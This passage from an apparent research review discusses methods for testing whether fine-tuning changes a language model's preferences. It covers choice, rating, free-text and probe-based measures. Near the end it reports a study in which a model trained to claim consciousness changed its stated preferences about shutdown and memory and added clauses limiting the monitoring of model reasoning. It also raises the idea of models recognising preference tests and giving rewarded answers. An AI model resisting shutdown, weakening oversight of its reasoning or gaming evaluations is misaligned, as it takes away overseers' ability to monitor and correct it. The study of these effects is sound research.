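Another experiment in the same paper did use two formats. GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 stories in which characters argued for helping either future generations or people alive today. In one set, the characters on the future side had connections to elite universities and those on the present side to less prestigious ones. A second set reversed this, and a control set assigned the universities at random. The researchers expected the model to adopt the views of the elite characters. They tested it with open questions about moral priorities and with choices between charities:

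| Training stories | Future-focused free text | Future-focused charity choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Control | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The last two rows differ by 34 points in free text and 27 in choices. However, which edit had an effect relative to the control depends on the format. The edit favouring the future raised the free-text result by 27 points and the choice result by only 3, while the edit favouring the present lowered the free-text result by 6 and the choice result by 24.

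Under VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, if the two formats measure a single preference, the ratio of the free-text change to the choice change should be the same for both edits. The ratios are about 10.5 and 0.26. Converting the percentages to log-odds, which reduces the influence of floors and ceilings, gives 9.3 and 0.34. A single preference therefore fits these averages badly, although the small changes are uncertain with four training runs per condition. The free-text and choice tests also asked about somewhat different subjects.

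Without the control, the edit that favoured the present would seem to have raised the model's future-focused charity choices from 16.3% to 44.8%.

A weak change can also appear in one test and not in another. In a separate experiment in *Story Imprinting*, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helper who gave harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 then gave harmful advice in 16% of open conversations with a rude user, but almost never chose the unsafe option in tests with fixed messages that offered a safe and an unsafe option. When 2,000 of the stories showed this behaviour, the model chose the unsafe option in 8% to 64% of the fixed tests, depending on the scenario.

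### From first-person reactions to other behaviour

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest range of measures, though it targets beliefs about oneself rather than preferences. In Aaron Beck's theory of cognitive therapy, a core belief such as "I am incapable" affects a person's immediate thoughts, explanations and actions. The researchers therefore trained ten models on immediate thoughts alone and tested whether the belief and its other effects also appeared.

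Each trained copy learned from about 343 short reactions to everyday events, all expressing the same one of six beliefs about oneself: worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. The main test described new situations and offered six replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. On questions about coping, memory and other matters besides immediate thoughts, the share of choices matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%.

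A general shift towards positive or negative answers explains only part of this. Among choices with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief, 46% to 52% matched that belief, compared with 33% expected by chance. But much of the shift did not depend on the situation. The researchers measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from its score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift then fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer distinguished the trained belief from others with the same tone. Training seems to have made certain sentences more likely after almost any question.

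On established rating scales for qualities such as self-esteem and loneliness, the trained models became generally more positive or negative, but the scale that matched the trained belief usually did not change most. It changed most for none of the three pairs of beliefs in Llama-3.1-8B and for one of the three in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers instead scored the scales from reply likelihoods, the matching scale changed most for two of the three pairs in each model, so the scales appeared to distinguish the beliefs better.

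The researchers also predicted which pair of beliefs would most affect each of 17 behavioural measures. Two predictions held in all five sets of trained models. Models trained as worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained as worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 points in four sets and 6.9 in the fifth. Models trained as incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" than models trained as capable. Even on questions both versions could answer correctly, the incapable version chose this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

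Several other measures, including confidence and giving up on hard problems, changed with any negative belief. Willingness to accept an unfavourable division changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and conformity did not change.

A prompt could produce most of the main behavioural effects without training. Wu and colleagues described the belief in the prompt, sometimes with examples, and tested four models on four tasks. The expected effect appeared in 14 of the 16 combinations, and both failures were in Qwen3-8B on tasks linked to competence. They conclude that the belief causes the behaviour, not fine-tuning itself. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that training teaches the model to play a person with that belief, and these behavioural tests cannot distinguish the two explanations. The tests also compared the probabilities of set answers, so it is unclear how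 often the models would behave this way when writing freely.

### What separates transfer from non-transfer

The choice between training and prompting a model does not explain why the results differ. Wu and colleagues changed behaviour with both methods, and Song and colleagues found little agreement between questionnaire answers and replies after either one.

The amount and variety of training data don't explain these differences either. Training on a few hundred multiple-choice questions changed free-text responses, while instruction tuning, which uses far broader data, changed questionnaire answers and replies in unrelated ways. The successful edits share a consistent target. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the training reactions, and the trained belief became less distinct when the replacements expressed other beliefs than when they were neutral. The reinforcement-learning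 experiment by Dierking and colleagues gave a similar result. At the strongest setting, models chose the majority side by default 93% of the time when 75% of the training labels favoured it, but only 70% when 55% did. Instruction tuning rewards many qualities at once, so there is no reason to expect it to move every measure of one value together.

How much of a change carries over depends on how different the formats are, but they don't need similar wording. Wu and colleagues' models kept only 44% to 88% of the shift without the instructions used in training. But stories about body language changed explicit choices between tasks, even though the two formats looked almost nothing alike.

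A better explanation may be how easily the model can recognise the trained subject in the test. The cultural dilemmas, the choice between tasks and the six replies about oneself all presented that subject explicitly. Song and colleagues' realistic replies did not, and the agreement disappeared there. However, "I don't know" answers increased even though a factual question doesn't mention competence, so recognition is probably only part of the explanation. The studies also differ in their models, targets and measures, so comparing them can only suggest a cause.

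### Methods that these studies did not combine

The studies cover only parts of the full set of methods:

| Study | How the model was changed | How the change was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dierking and colleagues | Multiple-choice training | Two-option choices, free text |
| Song and colleagues | Instruction tuning, persona prompts | Ratings, reply probabilities |
| *Story Imprinting* | Stories | Two-option choices, with free text for moral priorities; conversations for harmful advice |
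| Wu and colleagues | First-person reactions, prompts | Six-option choices, ratings, behavioural tasks scored by probability |

None of these studies tested one edit by combining pairwise choices, ratings, rankings, free text and choices that require a sacrifice. None asked the model to rank a list or give anything up. Wu and colleagues' negotiation and trust games came closest to requiring a sacrifice, but the models' answers had no consequences for them.

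The studies also did not estimate each method's loading before the change, so a researcher cannot fully apply the earlier table of patterns to their results.

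## Choosing methods that share little with the training format

To tell a real change of preference from one tied to the training format, a researcher needs at least one method that the format-bound change does not affect. Picking that method by appearance is risky, because a model can rely on the same habit, such as recognising the subject, in formats as different as ratings and A-or-B questions.

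### When two methods are independent

Two methods are independent when their errors are unrelated once the trait is fixed. Error here means everything in a score apart from the trait, including method effects as well as random noise. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the errors of two methods and $T$ is the trait, the condition is

$$\text{Cov}(u_1,u_2\mid T)=0$$

Models with exactly the same preference for a carbon tax will still vary in how highly they rate it and how often they choose it. If the rating and choice methods are independent, the models that rate the tax unusually high are no more likely than the others to choose it unusually often.

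Methods that look different can still have related errors. If some models praise whatever a prompt mentions, those models will score too high on both a written paragraph and a 0-to-10 rating. Two A-or-B tests may have almost unrelated errors, even though they share a format, if option order is their only method effect and both average over the two orders.

Editing a model can create errors that the original model didn't have. For example, training might teach it to side with the citizens' assembly whenever a prompt mentions public policy. Ratings and choices would then share an error in the edited model, even if they were independent in the original. A test of an edit therefore also requires that the surplus in the training format not extend to the other method.

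Correlations can reveal some shared errors. If four methods are independent, then

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

because each product equals all four loadings multiplied together. With the earlier loadings for choices (0.80), ratings (0.70), rankings (0.75) and free text (0.50), each product is 0.21. If rankings and free text share an error that adds 0.20 to their correlation, the first product rises to 0.32 and the others stay at 0.21, which exposes the problem. But if an error adds 0.20 to every correlation, the products are all about 0.44, and the error looks like part of the trait. *EviDial* (2026), which applies Campbell and Fiske's matrix to symptoms of depression, notes that assessing whether errors are related takes additional assumptions or an external reference. A researcher therefore also has to consider what the methods have in common.

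### What a test can share with the training data

A test can share at least eight features with an edit's training data. The table uses the citizens' assembly edit as an example:

| Feature | In the training data | A habit that could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Question form | Two written outcomes | Picking the more public-spirited of two options |
| Answer form | One letter | Favouring a particular token |
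| Subject matter | The same 373 outcomes | Remembering which outcomes usually win |
| Revealing wording | The policy is named openly | Recognising the subject and giving the expected view |
| First-person framing | The model is asked what it would prefer | Describing itself as an environmentalist |
| System prompt or context | A bare question | Answering differently when a prompt looks like a test |
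| Stakes | None | Favouring an option only when it costs nothing |
| Scorer | Token probabilities | Satisfying one scoring rule |

Revealing wording is the feature that Song and colleagues' rewritten questionnaire items tried to remove.

A single instruction can carry several of these features. In training, Dierking and colleagues used a system message (standing instructions placed before the question) that revealed the subject and fixed the form of the answer by telling the model to reply with exactly one of the listed responses. Their reward models learned from option sentences under the same system message, so their scores also depended on that context.

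Changing one feature at a time can show which features a result depends on. If a shift in ratings disappears when only the system message changes, the shift probably depended on that message.

### Deployment context

Context is easy to overlook because most preference tests consist of a bare question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared bare questions with questions set inside a task. The researchers had five models choose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death or receiving money. In four contexts, the model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In the fifth, it saw only the question. The researchers used each model's 122,500 choices to fit separate utilities for each context.

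They then calculated exchange rates between outcomes. For example, if averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, the exchange rate is 2. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five exchange rates by the smallest. The median ratio, averaged across models, was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model might therefore value one outcome twice as much as another in one context and almost five times as much in a different context.

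Part of the 2.47 must be noise, because the largest of five imprecise estimates always exceeds the smallest. Exchange rates also become unstable when a utility is close to zero. The overall order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Context therefore affects how strongly a model prefers something, and how it ranks outcomes of similar value, more than whether it prefers a saved life to a debt.

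A second experiment better separates the effect of context from noise. The models compared countries on qualities such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, did so in 5%, about as often as expected by chance. Putting an A-or-B question inside a writing task is therefore a more demanding test than rewording it.

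A bare question is also a context. Across the five models, bare questions produced the second most unusual rankings of outcomes, after the Reddit post. An edit trained only on bare questions might work best in that setting, and testing with more bare questions would not reveal this. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

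### One judge for two tests

Two free-text tests can give the same wrong result because the same model judges both. Suppose an edit makes a model's writing more emphatic without changing its preference, and the judge scores emphatic writing as stronger support. As a result, scores for a paragraph about the carbon tax and for a letter of advice both rise by 0.4 standard deviations. If both tests have a loading of 0.5, each implies that the preference rose by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, although it did not change.

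Hiding which model wrote each reply prevents bias towards the expected result, but it does not remove this error, because the emphasis is still in the text. The low number of effective votes among nine judges suggests that a second judge model may make the same mistake. It is better to have people score a random sample of the replies, or to include a test that needs no judge. A reward model that scored the answers during training should not judge the tests either, because the edit has already raised the scores that model gives.

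*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Oscar Gilg and colleagues, includes a simple check of this kind. Three models from different companies judged whether prompts were harmful or benign, and the researchers kept a pair of prompts when at least two judges accepted it. The researchers labelled 30 of the prompts without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed with the judges on 29. Thirty prompts are enough to catch a judge that often confuses harmful with benign. A score for how strongly a letter supports a carbon tax would need a larger check, because people and judges can differ by degrees.

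### Six candidate tests for one edit

Suppose an edit trained a model on A-or-B questions to favour climate policies. The training questions used the wording of Mazeika and colleagues, who ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A researcher is considering six tests:

- **Paraphrased choice:** the model says which of two outcomes it would rather see, answering 1 or 2.
- **Self-prediction:** the model predicts which letter it would give if someone asked it to choose.
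- **Rating:** the model rates each outcome alone from 0 to 10.
- **Ranking:** the model sorts a dozen outcomes.
- **Advice:** a town councillor asks how to spend a budget surplus, and the model writes a memo. People who don't know which model wrote it, or what the edit was for, score its support for climate spending.
- **Choose-then-do:** the model picks one of two editing jobs, on emissions rules or on museum conservation, and then has to do it.

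In the table, 1 means that a test shares the feature with the training data, ½ that it partly does, and 0 that it does not:

| Feature | Paraphrased choice | Self-prediction | Rating | Ranking | Advice | Choose-then-do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question form | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Answer form | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Subject matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Revealing wording | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
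| First-person framing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scorer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total shared** | **8** | **8** | **6½** | **6½** | **2** | **4½** |

The totals are only a rough guide, because some features matter more than others and one shared feature can be enough to carry a habit over from training to the test. They still help identify tests that add little. The researcher can drop self-prediction, which shares every feature with the training format and correlated at 0.99 with forced choice in Hung's study. The paraphrased choice is worth keeping, but as a measure of the trained format that the researcher can use to estimate the surplus.

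The tests also need to differ from one another. Ratings and rankings avoid the A-or-B format, but they have the other six features in common, so they do not count as two independent confirmations.

A sensible final battery is the paraphrased choice, the rating, the advice task and the choose-then-do task, with the ranking used only during development. The choose-then-do task still offers two options, so the researcher could instead give the model an inbox of ten jobs and let it choose which file to open. That would lower the question-form score to ½ and the answer-form score to 0, for a total of 3½.

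### Tests that are too close or too far

Cheung and Slavin (2016) analysed 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, as summarised in Best Evidence's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). An earlier article by Slavin and Madden identifies one cause, which is that some tests cover content that only the pupils in the programme studied. Effects are much larger on these tests. Slavin and Madden recommend that reviewers exclude such results or at least report them separately, which is also a good rule for results in an edit's training format.

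An independent test can match a programme so poorly that it misses a real benefit, while a developer's test can match it too closely, as Gilbert and Soland (2026) point out in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*. They analysed 54 effects from 32 randomised trials and found a gap of 0.14 standard deviations between the two kinds of test.

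Part of the gap may come from particular questions. If a programme teaches the exact wording of one question, pupils will improve on that question without learning much else. When Gilbert and Soland accounted for differences in the effect between questions, the gap fell only to 0.12. But Halpin's *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses* attributes 68% of the gap to such differences for an intervention with an effect of 0.30 on the researchers' test and 0.05 on an independent one. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gap they explain, but they are easy to check for. In one trial that Gilbert and Soland describe, removing a single question reduced the effect by 40%. A researcher testing an edit can likewise remove one outcome at a time to see whether the change in preference depends on a few of them.

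Moving further from the training format usually makes a test noisier. A memo about a town budget depends on the local details, the model's guess about what the councillor wants and the person who scores it. A low score for reliability can hide a successful edit, so the researcher should measure each method's reliability on the unedited model before training starts. If one case has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ similar cases has reliability

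$$r_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If one advice case has a reliability of 0.30, ten cases together have a reliability of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81, about the same as a single rating with a reliability of 0.80. The loading cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so it is at most 0.55 for one advice case and 0.90 for ten. The cases should be different, because repeating the same memo reduces only random variation. Similarly, extra repeats helped less than extra instruments in Hung's data.

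Some methods also produce more unusable answers than others. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, models gave a usable answer to 92.3% of questions on the verbal ramp but only 71.9% when asked directly for an exchange rate. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of all scored questions. If an edit changes which questions a model refuses, the scores before and after the edit will cover different questions. The researcher should therefore compare the edited copy and its control only on questions that both answered, and report the refusals separately.

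A method can be highly reliable without being informative about a preference, as the effort test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* showed. Each method that shares little with the training format therefore also needs a positive control.

### Recombining features that went together in training

A test in a new format can still share a surface feature with the training data. Suppose the climate options in the training questions were usually written in more formal language than the alternatives. The edit might have taught the model to favour formal language, which could affect its ratings, rankings and advice as well as its choices.

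*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of confusion. It shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which a value and a style always go together. For example, the user might always prefer a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informally worded one that promotes justice. The test then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose the informally worded option that avoids harm or the formally worded one that promotes justice.

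Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised this share somewhat, but it stayed below 50%. The examples fitted both the value and the style equally well, so following the style was not a mistake. The result shows which of the two explanations the models favoured.

The models in the benchmark learned from examples in the prompt and predicted someone else's choices, so the 30% may not apply to fine-tuning or to a model's own preferences. The design is still useful for testing an edit. Suppose the edited model picks the climate option in 90% of pairs where that option is the more formal one, and in 30% of pairs where it is the less formal one. In log-odds, these shares are 2.20 and −0.85. If the effects of subject ($v$) and style ($s$) add together, then

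$$v+s=2.20,\qquad v-s=-0.85$$

so $v$ is 0.67 and $s$ is 1.52. Style has more than twice the effect of the subject. The researcher should subtract the same figures for the control copy, since the original model may already have favoured formal language.

This test keeps the A-or-B format, so it cannot detect a habit tied to that format. It complements the more distant methods, which may not detect a habit tied to style.

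### Keeping an instrument back

Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. A researcher who uses scores on an instrument to choose between checkpoints has made that instrument part of training, even if the model never learned from its questions.

Some of the resulting bias comes from noise. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the instrument has a standard error of 0.2, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.54 × 0.2 = 0.31 too high on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again removes this error, but not a surplus specific to the instrument. If one checkpoint has learned to give extreme ratings and another has a stronger preference for climate policy, selecting by ratings may favour the first, which will give extreme ratings again when retested. The same bias can arise when ratings are used to choose the learning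 rate, the amount of data or the wording of the training questions.

To avoid this, the researcher should hold back at least one instrument, fixing its prompts, scoring rule and predicted result before training and using it only once, on the final model. If the edit fails and the researcher trains again to improve the result, that instrument no longer counts as held back, so a long project needs more than one. The held-back instrument should also use a different method from the instruments used for selection. If those were ratings, a model could still score well on a new set of ratings just by giving extreme answers. In the climate example, the advice task is a good candidate because it shares the least with both the training data and the ranking used in development.

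New questions can also overlap with old ones by accident. Gilg and colleagues used 50 pairs of tasks to choose where to intervene in a model, then tested the result on 150 pairs drawn separately from the same pool. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. The researchers also chose the strongest intervention to display after seeing the results, so they call the reported range exploratory. The effect was so large that the overlap and the late choice probably matter little, but a modest change in preference could easily depend on them.

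### Reading preferences from activations

An internal readout estimates a preference from a model's activations instead of its answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a number. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes to utilities from pairwise choices between tasks:

$$\hat\mu=w^{\top}x+b$$

Here $x$ is the model's activations after it has read one task, $w$ and $b$ are fitted weights, and $\hat\mu$ is the predicted utility. On held-out tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. For subjects absent from the probe's training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

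A probe can still be affected by the pairwise format, even though the model doesn't have to answer anything, because the numbers used to fit it came from pairwise answers. If those answers reflect a habit as well as a preference, the probe will learn to predict both if the activations contain information about both. For example, if a model tends to choose tasks with clearer instructions when forced to pick, the probe may partly measure clarity.

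Researchers can remove some of these effects through the way they collect activations. Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe on activations from tasks the model read one at a time, and they randomised the order of the options in the choices. Option order therefore cannot explain the probe's accuracy. Activations from the choice prompt would carry more of the format. When the researchers copied activations from the end of one choice prompt into the same prompt with the options reversed, the model's choice flipped about 84% of the time. When the second prompt contained entirely different tasks, the choice still flipped about 31% of the time. Some of the copied information apparently encoded which position to pick, regardless of the task in that position.

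High accuracy on pairs can also be misleading. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to use a model's activations to predict which of two replies a person preferred. The first version of the work reported 95.2% accuracy, which fell to about 65% after further controls. The same controls would be sensible when predicting a model's own preferences.

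Other evidence suggests that the probe in Gemma-3-27B measures more than a habit of choosing. Adding its direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other moved the share of choices for the first task from about 1% to 99%. The same direction also changed how willing the model said it was to do a task when no alternative was offered. But other directions are also involved, because removing this one left about 98% of choices unchanged. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities even better, but steering with it hardly affected choices.

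Refitting a probe to the edited model's pairwise choices would be a circular test of the edit, since the new probe would learn to predict the trained answers whether or not anything else had changed. Applying the original probe avoids this, but fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents preferences. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic character that chose the harmful task 78% of the time. A probe fitted to the original model's preferences could not track the change. It correlated at only −0.10 with the new model's utilities, while a probe fitted to the new model reached 0.71. Transfer worked better for eleven milder characters trained into Llama-3.1-8B, so the original probe may still work after a small edit.

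A third option is to fit a probe to something other than choices. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that gave AI users different motives, such as being helpful or exploitative. To test what the copies believed, they fitted a truth probe on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to the copies. In each copy, the probe scored claims from that copy's own documents as truer than the competing claims. The probe's data did not resemble the documents or the questions about users, so a shared format is unlikely to explain the result.

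The readout still did not predict everything the models did. Copies trained on the exploitative descriptions reported less trust on a questionnaire but sent an unfamiliar partner more money in a trust game than the original model did. The probe also measures belief. No equally neutral set of statements exists for preference, so the researcher has to get the labels from some measurement method. Labels based on scores from blind-judged advice would at least not inherit the A-or-B format.

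The researcher needs to check that a probe still works after the edit, whichever labels they use. In Gilg and colleagues' models, instructions such as "you adore cheese" changed both the models' choices and the probe's scores, and the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95 on tasks about the named subject. A researcher can give the edited model similar instructions on subjects outside the edit. If the old probe still responds to the cheese instruction but shows no change for climate policy, the subject of the edit, that is some evidence against a real change of preference. If it no longer responds to the cheese instruction, its result for climate policy means little.

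## From agreement to a real preference: the premises and their objections

A researcher who finds the same change in several unlike methods will usually conclude that the preference changed. The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. If a model has a preference, the preference influences every method.
2. The methods' errors are independent.
3. What a model learns about one format does not spread to unlike formats.
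4. Therefore, a change in all the methods is a change in the preference, and a change in the trained format alone is not.

A shift in the results of every method is evidence of a real change in preference only if the methods' errors are independent and habits learned in one format don't carry over to others. If the methods the model wasn't trained on show no shift, that is evidence against a real change only if a preference influences every method. None of these premises is exactly true, and each conclusion is stronger the closer its premises are to being true.

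### Preference reversals

People's choices give some reason to doubt that a preference influences every method. If someone has a stable preference between two bets, they should choose the bet on which they would put the higher price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs such as:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
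- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

They asked 173 students to choose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The table gives the results for six pairs:

| | Higher price on the safer bet | Higher price on the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
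| **Chose the safer bet** | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| **Chose the riskier bet** | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet about half the time but put the higher price on it in only 11.6% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. David Grether and Charles Plott made these preference reversals famous among economists in 1979. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

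Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, a larger prize on the riskier bet raised its price relative to the safer bet's but did not affect choices. A larger possible loss affected choices but not prices.

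This is a serious problem for the premise. Suppose a treatment made people more afraid of losing money. Their choices would change, but the prices they gave would hardly change, and a researcher comparing the two methods might wrongly conclude that the effect was tied to the format. Similarly, an edit could make a model give more weight to the cost of a climate policy, when only some methods are sensitive to cost.

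*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical view, held by Paul Slovic (1995) and other psychologists, that people have no stable preference to report and construct one in each situation. If the same is true of language models, there may be no single preference for an edit to change. An edit could still change the results of every method if it made climate seem more important whenever the model constructed an answer. Agreement between the methods would then still be evidence of a common cause, but the cause would be the importance the model gave climate rather than a stored ranking of outcomes.

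### Noise around a stable preference

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that choices and prices can disagree even when preferences are stable. In their model, a person has a fixed value $y^*$ for a lottery, but random noise affects each answer, and choices may be noisier than valuations. If the noise is normal, the probabilities of choosing a sure sum $y$ over the lottery, and of valuing the lottery below $y$, are

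$$P_{\text{choice}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-y^*}{\sigma_c}\right),\qquad P_{\text{valuation}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-y^*}{\sigma_v}\right)$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the noise. Suppose a lottery is worth $12 to someone, and the sure sum is $14. If $\sigma_c$ is 8 and $\sigma_v$ is 2, the person will choose the sure sum 60% of the time but value the lottery below $14 in 84% of attempts. The preference is the same in both cases.

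Symmetric noise can bring either of an individual's figures closer to 50%, but it can't push one above 50% and the other below. In a group, the two figures can fall on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose half of a group prefers the sure sum and always chooses it, but gives almost random valuations. The other half prefers the lottery and consistently values it more highly, but chooses almost at random. About 75% of the group's choices will favour the sure sum, but only about 25% of its valuations will, although nobody's preference has changed.

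To test real data, the researchers assumed that noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and that preferences are symmetric around their average. Under these assumptions, the majority should favor the same option in both choices and valuations. In 323 earlier experiments, 45% broke this rule, but only 20% did so by more than chance could explain. The figures for 424 newer experiments were 23% and 12%. On this test, 80% to 90% of experiments are consistent with stable preferences.

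A more powerful test gave a different result. The newer experiments had collected choices and valuations from the same people, so the researchers could estimate the average preference behind each method. Assuming normal distributions, they rejected the hypothesis of equal averages in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. People were more cautious when making choices than when giving valuations in roughly half the sets, and less cautious in the other half. The rejections could also mean that the assumptions were wrong, since the valuations were visibly skewed.

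Noise also seems a poor explanation for the original reversals, because the students' choices would have to be almost random. Yet most students never described a preference as slight, and they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them. In another experiment, which used real payouts, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times but had priced the riskier bet higher each time. He said he was satisfied with his answers.

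So disagreement between two methods does not show that there is no stable preference, but noise can't explain all of the disagreement. The argument for testing an edit still holds with some disagreement, because it only requires each method's results to change when the preference changes, which can happen even if the methods have different biases.

Researchers can also ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, which is rarely possible with people, to test whether noise could explain a disagreement between two measures. Suppose a model chooses a carbon tax over a cash gift in 90% of trials. If it rates the tax higher in 60% of trials, noise alone could explain the difference. If it rates the gift higher in 70% of trials, symmetric noise could not explain the reversal, and the researcher should look for a method effect or a second preference.

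### Several orderings in one model

A language model could have stable preferences without having a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, tests this with seven open-weight models and four kinds of comparison, each covering 50 items. If a model has one ranking with the same noise on every item, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it picks the preferred item in the more lopsided of those two comparisons.

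Nearly all the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and option order fixed. In one set of dilemmas, the models had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. More noise on some items than others can break the rule, but it can't create a cycle like this one.

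The researchers then fitted a model that allows several rankings:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability that the language model uses ranking *k*, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made at random. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. In most cases, this mixture model predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, and the improvement was largest for the car dilemmas and comparisons of atomic half-lives.

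The number of rankings varied widely; for the car dilemmas, the effective number was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. The procedure allowed at most five rankings and was less reliable at five than at four or fewer, so the higher figure is uncertain. Extra rankings also don't always reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, comparing the populations of US cities, put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The researchers add that noise shared between comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence the rankings exist inside the models.

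If a model does have more than one ranking, an edit could change how often it uses each one without changing the rankings. Suppose the model chooses the carbon tax 90% of the time when it uses one ranking and 20% of the time when it uses another. If it uses the first ranking for 40% of A-or-B questions and the second for the rest, it will choose the tax in 48% of trials. If an edit raises the 40% to 80% for A-or-B questions only, it will choose the tax in 76% of trials, but its ratings will stay the same. The change is format-bound, even though both rankings may be real preferences that also influence the ratings.

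### Habits that spread to every method

Conversely, the measures can agree even though no preference changed. An edited model might have learned the sentence "I prefer strict climate policy" and be using it to answer any question on the subject. It might have adopted the character of an environmentalist, or learned to recognise a preference test and give the answer its training rewarded. Any of these could change pairwise choices, ratings, rankings and free text together.

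Agreement among methods is weaker evidence of a real change in preference if a single cause can spread a habit to all of them. Suppose a real change has a 0.8 chance of shifting the results of all three untrained methods, and a habit has a 0.3 chance of shifting any one of them. If the habit affects each method independently, the chance that it shifts all three is 0.3³, or 0.027, so a shift in all three is about 30 times as likely under a real change as under a habit. But if the habit is a learned sentence that affects either all three methods or none, the chance is 0.3, and the same result is only 2.7 times as likely under a real change. If a real change and a habit were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a real change would be 97% in the first case and 73% in the second.

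There is evidence that the effects of training can spread this way. *Position* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a leading model on about 600 questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. The model's answers then changed on 20 preferences that the training had not mentioned, including ones about shutdown, privacy of thought and lasting memory. The change also affected its work. Given editorial control over a proposal on AI transparency, the model added clauses that limited the monitoring of models' reasoning.

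So we can't assume that what a model learns in one format stays in that format when the training expresses a general idea about the model. The experiment does not show whether the model acquired new preferences or began playing the character of a conscious AI. A single system prompt had similar effects without changing any weights, so playing a character could be enough to produce these effects.

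### Two models with the same answers

One edited model might favour strict climate policy, while another has no such preference but plays a character who does. Both could make the same choices, give the same ratings and write equally supportive advice. Both could also pick the task on emissions rules when they have to do the task they choose. Agreement between these methods therefore can't distinguish the two models.

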